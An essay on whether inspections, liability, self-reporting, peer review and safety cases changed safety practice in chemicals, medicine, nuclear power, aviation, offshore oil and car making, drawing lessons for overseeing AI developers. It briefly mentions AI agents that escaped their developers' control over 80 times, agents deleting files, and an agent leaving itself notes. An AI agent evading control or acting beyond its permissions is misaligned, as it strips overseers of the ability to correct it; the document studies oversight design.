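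The best-studied scheme is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association created in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, covering matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

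The codes set out what companies had to organise, but not what results they had to achieve. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. It assessed its own progress each year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the reports, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

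King and Lenox tested the scheme with pollution reports that factories must file with the US government. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual pollution was above or below that figure.

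Companies that joined in 1990 were dirtier on this measure than those that stayed out, and they then improved more slowly. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990 than before. But nearly all of the acceleration came from companies outside the scheme, while members improved at about the same rate as they had before it existed.

The evidence that membership slowed companies' progress is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. When King and Lenox compared companies with themselves before and after joining or leaving, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left after the first year, so this comparison relied on little data. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

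In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger re-examined the question using data up to 2001 and a method designed to account for which companies choose to join. They found that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar non-member plants. But in a second paper that year, they found that membership cut accidents by 69%.

The two results may differ because of who bears the harm. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and stops production, so a company that learns from its competitors how to prevent one has a strong reason to use the advice. Ordinary pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary scheme can spread useful knowledge among companies that already want to act on it, but it does much less to motivate companies that don't. Similarly, Larkfield might welcome an industry guide to stopping its agents from deleting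 its own files but ignore the chapter on viruses, which would mostly harm other people.

The association later changed the scheme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties would verify. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that his research had helped bring about the reforms. In his view, effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial checks of members' compliance.

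### Companies that report their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the Audit Policy, its scheme of reduced penalties mentioned earlier, in 1995. A company qualifies for the full reduction if it finds a violation through regular internal audits or a similar system, before a regulator would probably have found it. It must report the violation in writing within 21 days, normally fix it within 60 and take steps to prevent a recurrence. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it will not recommend prosecution. Repeated violations and those that caused or could have caused serious harm do not qualify. According to Toffel and Short, nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

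Admitting a violation is riskier than adopting a code of conduct, because it may attract regulators' attention. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, but another said he would be more suspicious, since a company that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them elsewhere.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations went on to comply better and pollute less, and that regulators inspected them less often. Fewer inspections also mean fewer chances to find violations, so the better compliance record is not very convincing on its own. Toffel and Short's earlier working paper of the same main title has stronger evidence: these facilities had fewer spills and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But that evidence was strong only for facilities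 with a good compliance record. Those with a history of violations did not measurably improve.

Caution is also warranted because facilities choose whether to report, and those that have already decided to improve are more likely to report. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico also found that over 90% of the violations that companies reported were paperwork violations, such as missing records. They suggested that some companies might be reporting minor violations to distract regulators from serious ones. An AI developer could do the same by publishing long lists of harmless quirks.

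*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act kept a promise to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

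The finding about threats seems to conflict with the evidence that fines prevent injuries. The difference may be that a fine punishes a particular fault, whereas a company threatened with punishment can put it off by promising to improve. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky summarises the research as showing that regulators' monitoring matters more than their threats when companies have promised to police themselves. Short adds that activists can monitor companies too.

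On this evidence, embedded evaluators should make a developer more likely to keep its promises, if the evaluators can see enough of its work. But the companies where such promises are most needed are also the least likely to keep them.

The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) summarises a study of manufacturers in which lower penalties for self-reported violations reduced pollution, while complete immunity generally increased it. Complete immunity may remove a company's reason to prevent violations as well as its reason to hide them. This supports giving AI developers the narrow legal shield proposed earlier rather than a broad one.

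### What the threat of a lawsuit does to doctors

The effect of liability is hard to isolate because almost everyone works under some threat of a lawsuit. The American military offers an exception. Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, but their families could, and so could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared these groups and studied what happened when base hospitals closed and patients had to go elsewhere.

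Doctors spent about 5% less on hospital care when the patient could not sue, and the patients did no worse on any outcome that Frakes and Gruber could measure. So the threat of a lawsuit apparently led doctors to order extra tests and treatments that achieved little. A change in practice can therefore be costly and lasting, and so pass two of the three tests, without making anybody safer.

Another study suggests that liability can work better when the law clearly defines good care. Some American states used to judge doctors by local custom and later switched to a national standard. Frakes and Anupam Jena found in 2016 that the quality of treatment seemed to improve where the new standard demanded better care than local custom had. Limits on damages made no detectable difference to quality. The standard of care that courts applied therefore seems to have mattered more than the amount doctors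 might have to pay for a mistake.

AI developers have no settled standard of that kind. A developer that fears lawsuits but doesn't know what a court will expect may run extra tests to appear diligent, as the military doctors did.

### How audits and rules can make things worse

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits reward whatever an auditor can easily check. An auditor can't repeat all the work of a hospital or a bank, so she examines the organisation's own system for checking its work. Organisations learn to produce the records she needs. Some have a special department deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff come to organise their work around what will leave a good record, which Power considers just as harmful.

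Suppose an auditor asks Larkfield for a complete report on every planned test. The testers can satisfy her most easily by planning 400 simple tests. They will then have less time for open-ended probing, which is harder to plan and document but turns up behaviour nobody had thought to list.

Power relies more on examples and reasoning than on measurement, and the evidence on inspections counts against the broadest version of his argument. California's inspectors checked machines and working conditions as well as files, and injuries fell. His criticism applies best to audits that check one document against another. It therefore applies more to the auditors discussed earlier who mainly read a developer's policies than to METR's staff at Anthropic, who can look at incidents directly.

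Detailed rules can also crowd out judgement. John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing home inspections in Australia, which had 31 broad standards, with those in the United States, which had over 500 specific rules. The Australian inspectors agreed with one another more, despite their less precise standards. No inspector can keep 500 rules in mind, so each American inspector tended to concentrate on a few favourites, and nursing homes learned to prepare for those. The Australians had to discuss whether residents were well cared for.

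Penalties can also weaken people's own motives for behaving well. In an experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled at those centres and stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently felt that they were now paying for a service instead of imposing on the staff. The experiment tested parents, not companies, and the fine was tiny, so it isn't evidence against large penalties. But it suggests that if companies faced a small fixed fine for skipping a safety test, engineers might come to see skipping it as acceptable as long as the company paid.

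### Making companies write and follow their own plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) offers a way around some of these problems. The law requires each company to study its own hazards, write a plan for dealing with them and follow it. US food safety law works this way for meat and seafood. A company must identify where its products could become contaminated, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record whether it keeps to them.

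| Approach | What the regulator decides | What it might require of Larkfield | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | What companies must do | Ask the model these 100 biology questions, with ten attempts at each | The rules go out of date as models change |
| Performance standards | What result they must achieve | Release no model that could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus | Nobody can reliably measure the result |
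| Management-based regulation | How they must plan | Identify the model's hazards, write a plan to test for them, follow it and keep records | Somebody has to judge whether the plan is any good |

Coglianese and Lazer recommend the last approach when companies differ too much for one set of rules and regulators cannot easily measure results. Both conditions hold for AI. The approach also answers part of Power's objection, because it relies on the engineers' own knowledge of the system instead of someone else's checklist.

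Some evidence suggests that outside pressure can change practice. In the 1990s, several American states began requiring factories that used toxic chemicals to write plans for using or releasing less of them. Lori Bennear compared factories in 14 such states with factories elsewhere, and found in 2007 that the planning laws had reduced toxic releases by roughly 30%. States that pass such laws may differ from others in ways that also reduce pollution, and the factories reported their own releases. Still, the result was much better than Responsible Care achieved with similar management practices. The obvious difference is that the state could punish a factory that did not write a plan.

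Massachusetts required factories to write plans but not to carry them out. Writing the plans was apparently enough to make some factories notice that they were wasting expensive chemicals. So requiring a company to examine its operations can change what it does when the fix saves money. Larkfield's biology test could lead to a two-month delay, and a planning requirement alone is unlikely to make the company volunteer for that. That would take the second half of Coglianese and Lazer's approach, in which the company must follow its plan and the regulator can check.

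A company can also write a plan only for show. Larkfield could promise to test for biological hazards "where appropriate" and then decide that testing was not appropriate. To prevent this, a regulator needs people who understand the technology well enough to reject a bad plan. Regulators often choose management-based regulation because they have fewer such people than the companies do.

### What injury and pollution figures leave out

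These studies measure injuries, violations and emissions. A worker who keeps his fingers because his employer bought a guard for the saw hardly cares whether the employer had come to value safety or feared another fine. But we cannot tell the employer's motive from these figures, and it affects what the employer will do about a hazard that no inspector knows about. Mendeloff and Gray's finding on back injuries is a useful clue to motive, though managers might have paid more attention to every kind of hazard because they feared another visit.

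Some of the figures are more trustworthy than others. Polluters reported their own pollution data, and a company can reduce its violations by learning what inspectors look for. Injury figures are harder to fake, especially when they come from insurance claims, but workers may still be too frightened to file one.

The worst AI hazards may cause no harm that researchers can count until it is too late to prevent a disaster. Researchers could not repeat Levine's study on disasters that have never happened, so they would have to measure something that comes earlier, such as whether developers look for dangerous abilities and report what they find. None of these studies measured that well.

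That is hard to do because a company that looks harder for problems can appear to get worse, like the well-led hospital units that recorded more medication errors. Levine recalls that in the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled. The factories had probably not become twice as dangerous. Outside pressure had made them record injuries they had previously left out, which is a real change in willingness to record bad news. Likewise, OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times may reflect poor control, good detection or both.

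Only a second, independent measurement can distinguish between these explanations, as repeat measurements did for Gujarat's pollution auditors. A regulator could randomly pick a few tests that a developer had considered but dropped, and pay someone else to run them. If these tests found dangerous abilities more often than the tests the developer chose to run, the developer would need to explain its choice. If the rate at which dropped tests found such abilities did not fall after a new law took effect, the law probably changed the developer's paperwork more than its willingness to look for them.

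## What nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil and car making show

Accidents at the workplaces in the inspection studies mostly hurt one person at a time, and researchers could compare hundreds of workplaces. An accident at a nuclear plant, on an airliner or on an oil platform can kill many people at once, which makes it more like the AI hazards that cause most concern. But each industry has only one history, so nobody knows how American reactors would have fared without the changes that followed Three Mile Island. Still, these histories describe what managers and engineers did for decades after a disaster, including years when few outsiders were watching.

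### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, so they recovered in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had written memos about the danger, but the operators in Pennsylvania never received the warning.

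After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission concluded that the nuclear industry had confused obeying the rules with being safe. Before the end of that year, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to hold one another to a higher standard than the law required. INPO is the best-known test of whether companies can police their own industry.

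About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers and managers on loan from other plants. The team spends around two weeks watching people work and asking them questions. INPO then writes a confidential report and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It also collects performance data between visits. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), a plant's staff can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry.

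Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the fullest account of how this changed behaviour. Once a year, INPO gathered the utilities' chief executives in private and showed them how every plant had scored. An executive who had neglected his plant had to sit among peers who knew he had neglected it and whose respect he wanted. They cared about his plant because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country. They also lost little by helping him, since most utilities had a local monopoly and did not compete for customers.

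The utilities also had a financial reason to care about safety at each other's plants, because the law makes every reactor owner help pay for the damage from a serious accident at anyone else's. Fear of a public backlash seems a better explanation for INPO than this liability, because in 1979 the law capped the contribution at $5m per reactor. The blogger Devanney, however, argues that INPO exists because the utilities belatedly realised they were liable. The utilities also insure their plants through a company they own jointly, which takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. Devanney says it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

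Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to the chief executives and the private reviews rather than to federal authority or penalties. But Rees reports that INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years while its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. The following January, INPO told Philadelphia Electric's board that the company's culture had to change, and the chairman and president soon left. Private criticism apparently worked only once the company needed the regulator's permission to restart.

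American nuclear plants ran better after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Claims Journal reports that a year after the accident, reactors operated about 60% of the time, and by 2010 they operated more than 90% of the time. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

INPO can't take all the credit for this. The NRC also tightened its rules on training and equipment after the accident, and stationed its own inspectors permanently at the plants. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that competition and mergers had raised reactors' output by about 10%. Competition can't explain the fall in emergency shutdowns, though, because most of it happened earlier.

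Running time is also a poor measure of safety, since a plant can increase it by postponing an inspection. The NRC wanted plants like Davis-Besse to check their reactor lids for cracks by the end of 2001. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to let it wait until February 2002. Workers then found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections, and paid $28m. INPO had been reviewing the plant for two decades and had not found the corrosion either.

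Peer review probably improved everyday work at many plants, but it depended on a regulator that could close them. Events may soon test that dependence. Participants at a February 2026 roundtable warned that a series of developments had challenged the NRC's independence, and suggested that INPO could publicly defend it (Center on Global Energy Policy, *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, 2026). If the NRC weakens and plants still keep their standards up, INPO deserves more credit than Rees's account gives it.

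### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's instructions allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

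The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. But the FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots had good reason to be wary. In 1976, the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes call the pilot for details, and remove everything that could identify her. They return part of the form to her as proof that she sent it.

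The system keeps her anonymous. If she broke a rule by accident, the FAA also will not fine her or suspend her licence, as long as she sent the report within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years.

| What the pilot reports | What happens |
|---|---|
| She flew at the wrong altitude by mistake | The FAA may record a violation if it learns of the mistake elsewhere, but waives the penalty |
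| She broke the rule deliberately | The FAA can't use her report against her, but it can punish her on other evidence |
| She was not qualified to make the flight | The same as for a deliberate violation |
| She had an accident | NASA passes the report, with her name, to the FAA and the accident investigators |
| She committed a crime | NASA passes the report, with her name, to the FAA and the Justice Department |

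A pilot who reports a mistake usually improves her legal position, unlike a company that finds a hazard in its product. Under the reporting system, investigators can still use radar data and other records.

The number of reports has grown from about 400 a month to several thousand. Fatal accidents on American airlines have become far rarer, but it is impossible to say how much the reports contributed. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to install a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, which would have prevented many accidents by itself. Simulators and engines improved too. Nobody can use the reports to count mistakes either, because pilots send them partly for the protection.

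The reports are better evidence of what makes people willing to report. Every year, tens of thousands of people describe their own errors because doing so is safer for them than keeping quiet. Staff at AI developers could report near misses to an outside body on similar terms. But few pilots want to fly at the wrong altitude, and few airlines profit when they do, so the system doesn't show what people would report when speaking up would lose their employer money.

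### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

Boeing is a better test of that. American law has let the aviation regulator, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), delegate some of its work since the 1920s, because it has never had enough experts to check everything itself. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2015) reports that the FAA has delegated work to whole organisations since 1956 and that the present programme came fully into use in 2009. More than 1,000 Boeing employees now approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The rules require them to act independently of Boeing when they do this, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

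The arrangement failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, it acted on false readings, the pilots lost control, and 346 people died.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames both Boeing and the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when the software activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had told the agency.

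A whistle-blower also gave the committee a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, while it was getting the MAX certified. Of the delegated staff who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. Boeing's chief executive replied that 97% understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Both figures can be right, so staff knowing how to report pressure is little evidence that they are free from it.

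After the crashes, Boeing created a board safety committee, a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up, and an ombudsperson for the delegated staff. It also moved the managers of those staff away from the engineers whose work the staff check.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing, November 2016 | More than 520 delegated staff | 39% had experienced undue pressure |
| FAA, May to July 2021 | 32 of about 1,400 delegated staff | 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence |
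| Independent survey backed by Boeing | Delegated staff | Many felt less pressure than before, but nearly 25% still feared retaliation |
| Boeing, May 2024 | About 2,100 factory staff | 47% agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards |

These results don't form a trend, because each survey asked different people a different question. Levin reported the 35% figure in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, but Fox Business reported in *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* that the FAA had spoken to only 32 people, so the figure represents about 11 of them. The best sign of improvement is the lower pressure Broderick describes in *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees*, though one in four inspectors were still frightened, which is a large share.

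Congress ordered a more thorough review, published in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It concluded that the new structure made it harder for managers to retaliate against delegated staff, but that they could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

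Much of the rest of the panel's report describes symbolic compliance. Some delegated engineers had new supervisors "on paper" but had little or no contact with them and still answered to the old ones. Boeing counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not measure what they had learned. When the panel asked for figures showing whether the changes to delegated work had made any difference, Boeing provided none. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but a manager might also have to investigate a report about his own department.

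Boeing also tied executives' pay to safety, but the panel calculated that product safety made up only about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022. In 2009, when the FAA asked manufacturers about safety management systems (procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a company), Boeing said it expected the benefits to be small. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing promised to adopt such a system, and the FAA accepted the finished version in 2020. The panel found the system's documents well designed to satisfy the regulator but hard for ordinary employees to apply to their work.

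The panel relied on interviews more than measurements, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. But an accident soon supported its findings. On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug, which covers an unused doorway, blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed it for a repair and put it back without four bolts. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) reports the investigators' view that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate for the two years before the accident, and that the FAA had not made Boeing fix a known and repeated problem with its records of removed parts.

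Before the blowout, the FAA audited the factory at least 18 times a year and normally gave Boeing one or two weeks' notice, according to *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a memo by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Afterwards, about 35 FAA staff spent six weeks examining Boeing and a supplier, with 48 hours' notice, and alleged 97 rule violations by Boeing. So audits can become routine, as safety training can, and a long series of them may find less than one audit that the company has little time to prepare for.

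The structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA also occurred inside a regulator, the FAA. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that FAA managers had started to expand the work they delegated to Boeing without knowing that colleagues were investigating complaints of undue pressure at the company.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1m. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated inspector to approve a 737 MAX that the inspector thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The alleged pressure came years after Boeing's reforms. Boeing later paid the fine, but the payment was not disclosed at the time (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). The fine was less than half an hour of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The FAA's decision after the blowout to limit 737 MAX production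 to 38 planes a month must have hurt Boeing far more.

Production seems to have improved since. In July, the FAA (2026) let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 planes. This followed a trial in which Boeing's delegated staff and FAA inspectors issued them in alternate weeks. Over eight months, the two groups found similar production quality. The trial is better evidence than any of the surveys because it compares what Boeing's inspectors found with what outsiders found. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, and checking finished planes is different from telling a powerful design team that its idea is dangerous. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that in November the inspector general began another review of the FAA's oversight.

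Boeing's delegated staff can refuse to approve a design, but Boeing controls their careers. Anthropic does not pay the METR staff who work inside the company as evaluators, but they have no power to refuse anything. No AI evaluators yet have both the power to refuse approval and financial independence from the developer, each of which helps protect the public.

### Oil platforms and the safety case

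The Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift did not know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and caught fire. Written permits showing which equipment was out of use were supposed to prevent such mistakes, but the permit for the valve was not with the one for the pump.

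At the time, Britain regulated oil platforms with detailed rules about equipment. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha weeks before the disaster and noticed nothing seriously wrong. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections too superficial to test whether a platform was safe. He also objected that the same government department was responsible for both regulating safety and promoting oil production.

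On his advice, the government gave the job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and replaced many of the detailed rules with a duty to write a safety case. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident, show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and explain how it will control them. It may not operate until HSE accepts the case. This reverses the burden of proof that Challenger's engineers faced. It is also meant to help people notice weaknesses in their platform by making them write down why it is safe.

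No disaster like Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since safety cases became compulsory in the mid-1990s, but this is only limited evidence that safety cases prevent such disasters. Even if one happened every 25 years on average, there would be about a 30% chance of going 30 years without one.

More frequent events give better evidence. Operators have reported serious oil and gas leaks to HSE since the early 1990s, and these leaks have fallen substantially. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster also compared European waters with those of the United States, which had kept to detailed rules. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The two regions also differ in the age of their platforms and the contractors they use,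 and Norway, which had its own system, accounts for part of the European figure. Still, such a large difference among the same companies suggests that their behaviour depends partly on the regulator.

A safety case can also go out of date as the platform deteriorates. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found badly maintained equipment on many of them, even though it had accepted a safety case for each one.

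The best-known safety case to fail altogether was written for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written the safety case with a team from the Ministry of Defence, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

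The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230, found that the safety case missed the main dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards it identified unresolved. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have found the fire risk and saved the aircraft.

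A bad safety case may be worse than none. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that the Nimrod safety case gave a false sense of security and diverted money from real safety work. It also quotes Lord Cullen, who wrote in a later report on a rail crash that safety cases should be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that people asked to make the case that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so she would rather they tried to show that it is dangerous.

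Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", perhaps for that reason. The government refused, though it accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations and created a new regulator for military aircraft in 2010, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). He did not give up on safety cases, and in a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building one to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on the person's attitude.

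Attitude is hard to regulate, but the Nimrod's safety case also differed from an oil platform's in who judged it. A North Sea operator has to satisfy HSE, which has no stake in the platform. The Ministry of Defence owned the Nimrods, needed them for a war, helped to write the safety case and then approved it. AI developers that write and internally approve safety cases for their own models are in much the same position. At Larkfield, the people who wanted to launch would decide whether the explanation for the score of 66 was good enough.

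### General Motors after the ignition switch

The General Motors case tests whether reforms last after outside oversight ends. GM's staff took more than a decade to recognise a deadly fault in an ignition switch. In May 2014, the company signed an order with the US car safety regulator, NHTSA. It paid a penalty of $35m, then the legal maximum, and agreed to report regularly to the regulator on possible safety defects for up to three years. NHTSA also published a 2008 GM training presentation that advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports.

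GM dismissed 15 employees and put one executive in charge of vehicle safety. It hired 35 more safety investigators and started Speak Up for Safety, a programme that let any employee report a possible defect. As part of its 2015 settlement with prosecutors, it accepted an independent monitor, Bart Schwartz, for three years. He reviewed how GM decided on recalls and how its engineers and lawyers shared information. A court dismissed the criminal charges in 2018, when the settlement ended.

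GM recalled about 27 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, up from fewer than a million the year before. Much of the increase came from a one-off clearance of old problems, and other manufacturers also recalled record numbers that year. With Congress, prosecutors and the press watching, GM would probably have recalled many of these vehicles even without the order.

The later record is mixed. Schwartz reported to prosecutors, not the public, so outsiders have to judge from how GM handled later defects. Its employees kept using Speak Up for Safety. GM has to tell NHTSA how it discovered each defect, and years after the order ended, many of these accounts still began with an employee's report to the programme. GM also acted fairly quickly when batteries in its Chevrolet Bolt electric cars caught fire. It recalled some of the cars in November 2020 and extended the recall to all of them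 in August 2021, at a cost of almost $2bn, most of which the battery maker later agreed to cover.

GM was less willing to recall about six million vehicles with airbag parts made by Takata. Similar parts had exploded in other manufacturers' cars and killed people. From 2016, GM repeatedly asked NHTSA to exempt it from the recall, and paid for a long study that it said showed its version was safe. NHTSA refused in November 2020, and GM carried out the recall. GM clearly still cared about the cost, but it had studied the danger and given the regulator its evidence, which was much better than how it had handled the ignition switch.

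In another case, GM seems to have acted more as it used to. In April 2025, it recalled about 600,000 trucks and SUVs in the United States because their engines could fail on the road. By then it had found around 28,000 complaints and incidents that might be related, about half of them involving a loss of power. It announced the recall only after NHTSA opened an investigation in January.

The reforms also failed to reach Cruise, the self-driving car company that GM bought in 2016. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging, but the company left it out of its first report to NHTSA. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

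The order and the monitor had covered how GM handles defects in ordinary cars. The changes that have lasted best, a reporting channel and a larger team of investigators, are also in that area. Cruise had its own managers and a different kind of product, and it made a mistake that GM's reforms were meant to prevent. An AI developer might similarly improve only the process that caused its last incident.

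### Where habits changed, and how AI differs

Companies changed their habits most where an outside body could stop their business. The NRC closed Peach Bottom, HSE can reject a safety case, and the FAA limited Boeing's production. Even NASA's lenient reporting system depends on this power, because a promise not to suspend a licence matters only if the FAA could otherwise suspend it. But the power was not enough by itself, since the FAA had it all along and did not use it in time to prevent either 737 MAX crash.

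It also mattered who received reports of problems. Pilots report their mistakes to people who can't punish them, while Boeing's delegated staff worried about their pay and their managers. INPO's visitors had run reactors, so they knew where to look, and they came back every couple of years for decades, whereas the monitor at GM left after three years.

Copying these arrangements for AI would be difficult, partly because there are so few frontier developers. Several dozen utilities belonged to INPO in its early years, and an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Pennsylvania without learning anything that would help the Ohio utility take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would see training methods that Anthropic wants to keep secret even from METR. It is also harder for a government to stop a company when there are few others. The NRC could close one nuclear plant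 while the others kept running, but Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, so a government would hesitate to stop either of them. It would also hesitate to stop an AI developer it considers irreplaceable.

AI also changes much faster than reactors or oil platforms. Those run for decades, so it makes sense to spend two years on a safety case or wait two years between visits. An AI developer may release several models in that time. Reviewers could examine how a company works, as INPO does, instead of examining each model, but the company may reorganise its safety teams several times between visits.

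INPO's reviewers could compare a poor plant with the best ones and show it what to copy. AI developers have no comparable standard of good practice. Pilots usually know when they have made a mistake, but engineers may disagree about whether an AI agent that leaves itself notes has done anything wrong.

The older industries also had long records of accidents and of smaller events that could lead to them, such as emergency shutdowns and gas leaks, so regulators could tell whether safety was improving without waiting for another disaster. AI developers have begun to collect similar events, but nobody can compare OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control with another developer's, or with its own next year, until developers agree on what to count. Britain had to define serious gas leaks before it could count them. A shared definition of an AI incident would cost less than almost anything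 else these industries did.

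## What AI developers changed under outside pressure

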